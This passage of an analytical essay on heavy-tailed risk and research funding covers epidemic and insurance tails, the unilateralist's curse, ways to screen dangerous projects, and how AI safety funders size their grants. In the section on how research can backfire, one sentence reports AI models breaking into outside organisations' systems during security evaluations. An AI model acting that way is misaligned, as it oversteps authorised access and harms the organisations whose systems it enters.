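An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive. Suppose, as an illustration, that death tolls for epidemics killing at least 1,000 people have α = 0.7 and a limit of 8 billion. The mean is then finite, at about 390,000 deaths, but about three quarters of it comes from deaths beyond the first 100 million in a single epidemic. Only one epidemic in 3,200 would kill more than 100 million, so the limit doesn't make the mean any easier to estimate from the historical record.

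All these figures describe the size of a harm once something has gone wrong. They don't give the probability that a research project will cause harm, or the harm per research dollar. The IT overruns come closest because they concern projects, but the harm there is only financial. For research that could cause an epidemic or a cyberattack, it is sensible to assume that the harm would have the same exponent as other epidemics or cyberattacks. That puts α below 1 for the most worrying projects, for harms up to whatever ceiling applies.

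### Why insurers fail to pool catastrophes

When losses are capped, sharing them becomes worthwhile once enough insurers take part, but such a pool may never form. Suppose each insurer covers one independent catastrophe, whose loss follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $100 million. Each insurer has $25 million to pay claims, and the members of a pool share all their losses equally.

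| Insurers in the pool | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that each one fails | 20% | 28% | 39% | 26% | 3% |

A pool makes its members safer only once it has about twenty of them, so two insurers have no reason to start one on their own.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, model a trap in which insurers decline to cover catastrophes and stay out of reinsurance, even though the market has enough capacity to share the risk fully. This trap can arise when losses are heavy-tailed and insurers have limited liability, so they can lose no more than their capital. A central agency might then be able to coordinate a way out. Ibragimov and Walden add that limited liability in effect makes utility convex for large losses, so concentrating risk can remain attractive even when every loss has a ceiling.

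Successful pooling creates a different problem, because all hundred insurers in the pool hold the same portfolio and so survive or fail together. They have a 3% chance of all failing. Without pooling, about twenty would fail, but the chance of losing all hundred would be practically zero. Each insurer reasonably prefers the pool, but a society that needs some insurers to survive might not. In *Diversification disasters*, Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2011) use a model of financial firms to show that diversification can be best for each firm and still bad for society. The social optimum involves less risk sharing and a lower chance of massive collapses, and the size of the problem depends heavily on how the risks are distributed.

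Some of this carries over to research. A funder has something like limited liability, because it can lose only its money and reputation while others bear the rest of the harm. It will tend to underrate the worst outcomes unless its staff deliberately count them. Funders can also fail together, for example if they all trust the same reviewer or the same security software.

Other parts of the insurance analogy don't carry over. An insurer can't prevent earthquakes, but a funder can sometimes prevent a project by declining to fund it, because nobody else will. Insurance losses also add up, whereas research harms often overlap, since publishing a dangerous method a second time does little further damage. Extra projects on the same method therefore raise the chance that it gets out, but add little to the harm if it does.

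### How research can backfire

Research intended to reduce a danger can bring it closer. Work on making AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful, which gives developers a reason to build more powerful ones sooner. The harm is lost time, and its size depends on whether anyone would have used that time to prepare.

Publication is riskier in one respect, because nobody can withdraw a result once others have read it. A paper that explains how a pathogen could spread more easily helps both vaccine designers and anyone who wants to cause an outbreak. Tests of dangerous abilities can also cause harm. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that AI models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during security evaluations.

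Having many independent funders makes these problems worse. Suppose a project does net harm, with a true value of −1, and each funder's estimate of that value has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. A single funder wrongly thinks the project worthwhile 16% of the time. If five funders assess it separately and any one of them can pay for it, it goes ahead 58% of the time. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse. The funder who acts is usually the one with the most optimistic error, even if all five are careful and well-meaning.

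If the project needs approval from a majority of the five, the chance falls to 3%. A majority would also approve a good project with a value of +1 97% of the time, compared with 84% for one funder deciding alone. Requiring all five to agree would be a mistake for ordinary projects, because they would approve the good one only 42% of the time. These figures assume independent errors. Funders who read the same reports and talk to the same experts make many of the same mistakes, so in practice a vote helps less.

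Before backing a project with a serious downside, a funder's staff should find out whether other funders have turned it down, and why. This gives the funder part of the benefit of a formal vote. If four informed funders declined because of the danger, that is strong evidence against the project.

### Whether failed projects do nothing or do harm

People who work on large-scale risks disagree about how common such harms are. One view is that a few projects solve an open problem or help people coordinate, and most of the others have no effect. In that case only the gains have a heavy tail, and the argument for diversifying applies with little change.

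The opposite view is that small, determined groups have often made things much worse. The usual example is the Black Hand, the Serbian secret society linked to the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. Without it, the First World War might not have happened, or might have taken another form. On this view, the lower tail of outcomes is about as heavy as the upper one. If both tail exponents are below 1, diversifying makes both breakthroughs and catastrophes more likely.

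The historical examples are mostly about politics and are weaker evidence about research, because someone else would often have made the same discovery a few years later. A project that brings a dangerous technology forward by two years is responsible only for the harm from those two extra years.

The two views are also more compatible than they sound. Most failed projects could do no harm while one in a thousand does enormous damage, and looking at typical failures wouldn't reveal the danger. Suppose a fund has made 200 grants without a serious accident. If each grant had a 1% chance of causing one, 13% of such funds would have a clean record. At a 0.1% chance, 82% would. A clean record therefore rules out little besides very frequent accidents.

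It makes more sense to judge each project by the harm it could cause. Experiments on transmissible pathogens could cause mass harm in an obvious way, while a historical survey has almost no way to do so. I expect the dangerous part of most research portfolios to be small and fairly easy to identify.

 

### What to do about a dangerous project

The options below run from preventing the harm to paying for it afterwards.

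Screening comes first because a few projects usually carry most of the danger. Suppose five of the fund's 100 proposals each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the others each have a 0.1% chance. Refusing the five and sharing their money among the rest removes more than 80% of the chance of a very large harm. If reviewers spot only three of the five, they still remove about half. Spreading the five projects' money over ten equally dangerous ones instead would multiply the chance of a very large harm from that money by about 1.2 at α = 0.7 and 0.7 at α = 1.5, assuming harm is proportional to the grant. The drawback of screening is that some dangerous projects are also the most promising, so refusing them may give up a breakthrough.

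If a project is too valuable to refuse, the fund can cap its size. The cap should apply to whatever drives the harm, such as the number of users or the quantity of a pathogen, because a smaller grant may not help. Halving the exposure cuts the chance of a very large harm to 35% of its original value at α = 1.5, but only to 62% at α = 0.7. Halving the chance of an accident halves the chance of a very large harm at every α. When α is below 1, the staff should therefore work on making accidents rarer before making them smaller. Dividing the money among several capped projects would undo part of the benefit, since each can have its own accident.

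Containment means keeping an accident inside the laboratory or the test system. If it works 99 times in 100, it cuts the danger by a factor of 100, whatever the tail exponent α is. A fund that divided a proportional exposure instead would need 10,000 independent projects to get the same reduction at α = 1.5, and no number would be enough at α = 1 or below. But many projects may rely on the same barrier, so one flaw can expose all of them. The staff should ask for evidence that someone has tried to break the barrier.

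The fund can also release money, or results, in stages. Suppose ten projects use a method that has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous method gives each project a 50% chance of an accident. If all ten start together, the expected number of accidents is 0.5. If they start one at a time and stop after the first accident, it is about 0.1. Staging causes delay, and the first accident could still be catastrophic. At α = 0.7, about one accident in five is more than ten times the minimum size. Reviews should therefore look for warning signs, such as a near miss or an unexpected ability, and not wait for damage.

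Insurance comes last because it pays for harm without preventing it. It is also hard to price. Suppose a $1 million grant carries a 1% chance of an accident whose cost follows a Pareto distribution with a minimum of $1 million and α = 0.7. The expected payout is about $240,000 if the policy has a $1 billion limit and about $2.1 million, twice the grant, if the limit is $1 trillion. With α = 1.5, it is about $30,000 under either limit.

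Research funders could insure each other, but a small pool would have the same problem as the small pools of insurers above. A more careful sharing rule does not solve it either. Miao and colleagues show that when each member pays the expected value of its own loss, given the pool's total, members can still face stochastically larger losses than they would alone, even when a common shock links the losses.

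An outside party is a better candidate to take on the losses. Chen and colleagues find that transferring infinite-mean losses to a party that has no such losses and tolerates more risk can benefit both sides. For research, that party would usually be a government. It could also require inspections in return for cover, and the inspections may be more useful than the cover, since no payment makes up for an epidemic that has killed millions of people.

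## How many AI safety grants to make, and how large

AI safety funders back research and policy work meant to keep AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Their grants range from $50 to $160 million, so the field has examples of nearly every way to split a budget.

### How funders split the money now

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder and draws mainly on the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations for small grants until it closed in August 2026. Manifund runs a platform where regrantors, who are given budgets to spend at their own discretion, publicly fund projects. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, began making grants at scale in 2026.

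Most of the figures below come from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders' public data. The Long-Term Future Fund's totals come from EA Funds, which ran it, and those for the regrantors come from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. Each average is the total divided by the number of grants.

| Funder | Period | Grants | Total | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | 232 | $409 million | $1.8 million |
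| Coefficient Giving | 2026, to mid-October | 88 | $287 million | $3.3 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | 88 | $34 million | $390,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 main round | 115 | $63 million | $549,000 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 2025 | 27 | $10 million | $370,000 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 2017–2026 | over 820 | just under $35 million | $43,000 |
| Manifund, whole platform | 2025 | 144 | $6 million | $42,000 |
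| Manifund, regrantors only | April 2025 to June 2026 | 146 | $2.0 million | $14,000 |
| BlueDot Impact | to November 2026 | 1,276 | $9.2 million | $7,200 |

Grant sizes vary widely around these averages. The regrantors' 146 grants ran from $50 to $200,000, with a median of about $6,500. The smaller half made up less than 10% of the money, and the ten largest made up 43%. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI safety grants up to about 2023 had a median of $100,000 and an average of $274,000. Coefficient's grants run from $12,000 to $160 million, so its median is very likely far below its average too. The Long-Term Future Fund's grants fell in a narrower range, typically $10,000 to $150,000.

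Government programmes fall between these extremes. AI Forge, which the American agencies DARPA and the National Science Foundation run together, plans to award university teams about $1.5 million each over one year. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project pools over £27 million from several backers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences.

Money is moving quickly towards larger grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding of $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and over $1 billion expected in 2026. Three commitments make up nearly 30% of that billion: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation; over $70 million to Redwood Research; and $68 million to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The public database behind the table omits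 the Resolution and Redwood grants, so Coefficient's average grant for 2026 is higher than $3.3 million.

The number of grants can be a poor guide to the number of projects. Five regrantors gave $365,000 to a single research group, Forethought. Conversely, one large grant may be split into many small ones. The *Grantmaking* page of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, describes a programme for academics and independent researchers that is funded by a single $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy. A $10 million grant to an established laboratory may also pay for a dozen unrelated projects. To judge how widely its money is spread, a funder should count the separate bets it pays for.

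### The case for a few large grants

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gave the best-known defence of risky philanthropy in a 2016 essay, *Hits-based Giving*. He argued that a funder should accept projects that are more than 90% likely to fail if a rare success would be valuable enough. This justifies tolerating failure, but it doesn't determine how many grants to make. EA Funds uses the same idea to support grants that are typically below $150,000, so an argument for large grants needs a further premise.

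One such premise is that very good teams are rare. Coefficient says that when it believes in a team, it wants to fund that team generously, with larger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete for staff. Some researchers go further and believe a handful of people do most of the useful thinking on the hardest alignment problems, so recruiting many more adds little. That favours concentrating grants if funders can recognise such people in advance, but those who joined a small field early may have been lucky as well as able.

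Some work also needs a minimum scale. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says it aims to put rigorous alignment research on a more even footing with the leading AI companies. Ten groups with a tenth of the money each might not be able to hire the people or buy the computing to attempt this. The grant is less of a single bet than its size implies, because only $108 million is guaranteed, and that includes a small budget for regranting. The other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs.

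The most practical argument for larger grants is that grantmakers are short of time. In 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, estimates that a new AI grantmaker there would move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that person, he says, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. A grantmaker who can investigate 30 proposals a year has to give an average of $1 million to move $30 million. At BlueDot's average grant size of $7,200, it would take more than 4,000 grants.

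Coefficient funds 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, and was recruiting grantmakers when Muehlhauser wrote, so neither source is neutral. Other funders report the same shortage, though. FAR.AI considers only researchers whom trusted experts nominate, because it can't evaluate more. Delay can also prevent new projects. Catherine Brewer, also at Coefficient, describes two researchers who were leaving a major AI company with other offers in hand, and thinks their new organisation probably wouldn't exist if the decision had been slower.

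Scarce reviewing time justifies larger grants only if the money would otherwise go unspent and no one else could review smaller grants. Coefficient has partly avoided the choice by having others make small grants. In September 2026 it handed its career-transition funding to BlueDot, whose grantmakers take five days on average to decide on a grant of up to $20,000.

### The case for many small grants

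Supporters of small grants mostly argue that funders are poor at predicting which projects will turn out best. EA Funds expects a meaningful share of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have known to ask for, so it wants to take applications from anyone. It also says that a first $25,000 often decides whether a pilot runs at all. Large funders rarely handle grants of that size.

In August 2023, four Manifund regrantors gave $143,000 to start Timaeus, an alignment research group. Open Philanthropy later gave Timaeus $1,557,000 for operating expenses (*Potential Risks from Advanced AI*), and the group eventually merged with Resolution. Manifund (2026) calculates that if its $143,000 had been an investment, it would have grown 53-fold to $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had spent on regranting in total.

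The calculation has two weaknesses. It values Timaeus by what Coefficient later paid for a much larger organisation, which reflects another funder's opinion and not the effect on safety. Manifund also picked its best grant out of more than 300 after the results were in, and almost any long record of heavy-tailed returns contains such a grant. The example is still good evidence that a small grant can start something that a large funder later wants to fund. MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, has a similar history. It began as a student side project with a $250,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019 and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people.

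Manifund also argues that, because of diminishing returns, the first $100,000 many people give away will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. A part-time regrantor knows a few promising people whom the professional has never met and funds the best of them first, so the advantage ends when those contacts run out. 80,000 Hours also warns of adverse selection, meaning that the proposals still looking for money may be those that other funders rejected for good reasons.

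### When payoff is not proportional to money

So far we have assumed that doubling a grant doubles its return. Both sides of the dispute reject this, because those who stress minimum scale think the return grows faster than the grant, and those who stress diminishing returns think it grows more slowly.

Suppose a grant with a share w of the budget returns w^β × X, where X is the random payoff the project would have if it received the whole budget. At β = 1 this is the proportional case. Doubling a grant multiplies its payoff by 1.62 at β = 0.7 and by 2.14 at β = 1.1. With n equal grants, the total is

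(X_1 + X_2 + … + X_n) / n^β.

The sum grows roughly in proportion to n if the mean is finite and, as with stable payoffs, like n^(1/α) if α is below 1. Write a for the larger of 1 and 1/α. The typical total is then proportional to

n^(a − β).

Concentrating the budget in fewer grants raises the typical total payoff only when β, the exponent on grant size, exceeds the larger of 1 and 1/α, where α is the tail index. That threshold is 1 for every α above 1, but it rises to 1.25 at α = 0.8 and 1.67 at α = 0.6. For a funder who believes payoffs have infinite mean, one big grant is therefore the better choice only if returns to size increase strongly.

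With w^β in place of w, the single-big-jump formula implies that n equal grants have n^(1 − αβ) times a single grant's chance of passing a very high threshold. A funder seeking to pass that threshold therefore does better by concentrating whenever β exceeds 1/α. This is the same condition as before when α is 1 or less, but a different one when the mean is finite. At α = 1.5, β only has to exceed 0.67, so such a funder may prefer one grant even when returns to size are diminishing.

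The dominance theorems apply only when β is at most 1. At β = 1.1, one grant of the whole budget always returns at least 1, while ten equal grants could return as little as 0.79. Spreading the budget can still give a higher chance of exceeding nearly every return level that matters, though not all of them.

Diminishing returns also reduce the extreme weights that differences in quality produce. At α = 0.8, a threshold-seeking funder should give a project twice as good as another 16 times as much money if payoffs are proportional to funding, but only 3.5 times as much if β = 0.7. Diminishing returns also matter to a small donor considering a famous project. With β = 0.7, the next dollar for an organisation that already has $160 million does as much as the next dollar for one with $100,000 only if the larger organisation is about nine times as good.

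### What studies of science funding have found

The chance that a grant produces an outstanding result is proportional to its size to the power αβ, which makes αβ easier to measure than α or β alone. If αβ is below 1, that chance rises less than proportionally with grant size, so many moderate grants produce more outstanding results per dollar than a few large ones. The measure of value hardly matters here. Citations compress differences in value, but if the more cited paper is always the more valuable one, the top 1% of papers by citations are also the top 1% by value.

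*Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) comes close to testing this. It studied university researchers in three disciplines who were funded by the Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council of Canada, and compared each person's funding with their impact over four years, measured by articles, citations, the most cited article, and the number of highly cited articles. Impact rose only weakly with funding, and generally at a decreasing rate, so larger grants produced less impact per dollar. Researchers whose funding increased did not predictably produce more. For the number of highly cited articles, a decreasing rate means that αβ is below 1.

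Mongeon and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, found the same pattern among 12,720 researchers in Quebec. Those with the most funding from 1998 to 2012 did not stand out in papers or citations from 2000 to 2013. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, screened 3,567 articles and examined 92 closely. Most of the arguments they collected favoured wider dispersal, and a substantial part of the empirical work found constant or diminishing returns to grant size.

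These comparisons are observational. Better researchers usually win larger grants, which makes grant size look more useful than it is, so the case against concentration is stronger than the comparisons suggest. But researchers in expensive fields need larger grants to produce the same number of papers, which biases the comparisons the other way.

Studies near a funding cut-off avoid much of this problem, because applicants just above and below it are nearly alike. Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, found that a US National Institutes of Health grant worth about $1.7 million led to roughly one more paper over five years, an increase of about 7%. Many of the unsuccessful applicants probably found money elsewhere. A funder who backs people others would also have backed should expect a similarly small effect.

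Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) applied the same method to US Department of Energy grants to small firms. A first award of $150,000 raised a firm's chance of later winning venture capital from about 10% to 19%. The later awards of about $1 million had little measurable effect. This study is the best evidence for small early grants, although it covers energy technology firms with a market to sell into.

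The strongest evidence for concentration comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives selected biologists generous support for years at a time and tolerates early failure. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 of its investigators with 393 similarly accomplished scientists, and estimated that the programme increased their output of papers by 39% and of papers in the most-cited 1% by 96%. But the institute's scientists received freedom and security along with the money, so the study can't isolate the effect of the amount.

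Together these results suggest that β is below 1 for individual academics who already have a working laboratory. They are much weaker evidence about β for a new organisation that needs twenty engineers and a large computing budget. Such an organisation probably has increasing returns up to some minimum scale and diminishing returns beyond it.

### Three ways to split $10 million

The fund with $10 million and comparable proposals can make one grant of $10 million, ten of $1 million or a hundred of $100,000. Payoffs are independent and follow a Pareto distribution, and they are measured in multiples of the smallest possible payoff of a $10 million grant. The medians are approximate.

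| α | β | Median total: one grant | Ten | A hundred | Chance of a very large total: one grant | Ten | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 13 | 58 | 1 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 11 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.05 |

At α = 0.8, making a hundred grants gives both the highest median total and the best chance of a very large total. This holds even with increasing returns to size at β = 1.1, because β is still below 1/α = 1.25. At α = 1.5 and β = 0.7, a hundred grants give a median total nearly seven times that of one grant and lower the chance of a very large total by only a fifth. Few funders would accept the lower median in exchange for the single grant's better chance of a very large total.

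The case for making a single grant is strong only in the last row. There, one grant is 20 times as likely as a hundred grants to produce a very large total, and its average return is 3, compared with 1.9 for a hundred. The medians barely differ. In that case, a funder who is risk-neutral or wants the best chance of a very large total should concentrate on one grant, while a cautious funder has little reason to.

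The chances in each row are relative to the chance with one grant. A very large total is much more likely at α = 0.8 than at 1.5, so a funder who is trying to reach a threshold and can't tell which value applies should again lean towards the upper rows, even though α for AI safety research is probably in the upper half of its plausible range.

### Adding a cost for each grant

Each proposal takes staff time, legal work and perhaps outside reviewers. If this costs $20,000 per grant, a hundred grants use $2 million of the budget and ten use $200,000. The median for a hundred grants then falls to about 50, 7, 9 and 1.3 in the four rows. The highest median still comes from a hundred grants in the first three rows and from ten grants in the last.

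A more thorough review, at $75,000 per grant, leaves only $2.5 million for a hundred grants:

| α | β | Median total: one grant | Ten | A hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12 | 22 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.4 |

Ten grants now have the highest median in three of the four rows. A funder who wants to make many small grants therefore has to review them cheaply, as BlueDot and Manifund do. Fully investigating a $100,000 proposal usually wastes money.

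A general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let k be the fixed cost of a grant, the part that buys no results. The typical total is then proportional to n^(a − β) times the fraction of the budget left after fixed costs, raised to the power β. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best size for a grant:

k / (1 − β/a),

provided that β is below a. If β is above a, the typical total is highest with a single grant.

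| α | β | Best grant if k = $20,000 | Best grant if k = $250,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | $45,000 | $570,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | $170,000 | $2.1 million |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | $67,000 | $830,000 |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | one grant | one grant |

The fixed cost can also include what the recipient must spend before any research starts. For one researcher with a laptop, this might be close to nothing, leaving mainly the cost of review. A new organisation needs an office, a payroll and a director, so $250,000 is a reasonable guess for its fixed cost. The formula is rough when it implies only a few grants, but it gives a useful order of magnitude. By this standard, the Long-Term Future Fund's average of $43,000 was sensible for individuals, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $390,000 to $549,000 is sensible for small organisations.

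The formula for the best grant size doesn't include the total budget. A fund that grows from $10 million to $1 billion should make a hundred times as many grants of the same size, as long as it can find enough equally good projects and people to review them. Coefficient is short of both, so its grants have grown with its budget. At α = 1.5 and β = 0.7, the formula would give a $160 million grant only if about $48 million of it were fixed cost. The case for Resolution therefore depends on the quality of its team, the shortage of comparable teams and the number of separate projects it will run.

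Cutting every applicant's budget to fund more of them can be worse than rejecting some. In 2026 the reviewers for grantmaking.ai, a new initiative housed under Manifund, endorsed 91 of 581 applications, and 33 projects received the round's $1 million, an average of $30,303 each. Splitting the money equally among all 91 would have given each about $11,000, which wouldn't cover the costs of a project with a fixed cost of $20,000.

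### Starting small and adding money

The histories of Timaeus and MATS suggest treating small grants as tests for larger ones. Suppose 40 applicants look alike, but each has a one-in-twenty chance of proving ten times as good as an ordinary one. Assume α = 1.5, β = 0.7 and no review costs. One plan gives each applicant $250,000. Another first gives each $50,000, then splits the remaining $8 million among those that prove excellent, or among all 40 if none does.

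If $50,000 is enough to reveal the excellent projects, the staged plan has about 2.4 times the expected payoff of the equal split. If the pilot results are pure noise and the fund gives the $8 million to two projects at random, the expected payoff is about a third lower than with the equal split. The choice depends on how much the fund can learn from a small grant, which varies by field. A prototype or a first experiment may be informative within six months. Policy research often isn't, because nobody can observe whether a decision would have gone the same way without a given paper.

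A staged plan also needs money in reserve. A small fund can rely on Coefficient or the Survival and Flourishing Fund to fund the second stage, but it then depends on their judgement about which pilots succeeded.

### A checklist for the split

1. Decide whether the fund wants a high average, a good typical result or the best chance of passing a high target. At α = 1.5 and β = 0.7, these goals favour different splits.
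2. Set aside the proposals that could cause serious harm, and judge them separately.
3. Estimate the fixed cost of reviewing and running each kind of project, and use it to set a usual grant size for each kind.
4. Ask every applicant what they would do with half the money and with twice as much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its recommenders for something similar, a curve showing how the value of another dollar to each applicant falls as the grant grows.
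5. Find out who else would pay. If another funder would have covered the project anyway, the grant mostly frees up that funder's money.
6. Rate the proposals in writing before deciding, and give far larger sums to the best-rated only if earlier ratings predicted results.
7. Group the grants that rest on the same assumption, and count the bets again.
8. Keep part of the budget for follow-on grants if early results will be informative.
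9. If good small proposals are waiting for review, give a budget to regrantors before raising the minimum grant.

Several signs suggest that a split has gone wrong:

- Money is left over at the end of the year while strong applicants are still waiting for an answer.
- Most recipients got a fixed fraction of what they asked for, and several then dropped the part of the plan that justified the grant.
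- The largest grants go to organisations that other funders already support, and the staff can't say what the extra money will add.
- Grant sizes differ a hundredfold, but nobody has checked whether the large grants did better per dollar than the small ones.
- The fund describes itself as hits-based, yet almost every project meets its stated goals.
- The staff defend the whole strategy by pointing to one famous success, whose early grant no one had rated above the others at the time.
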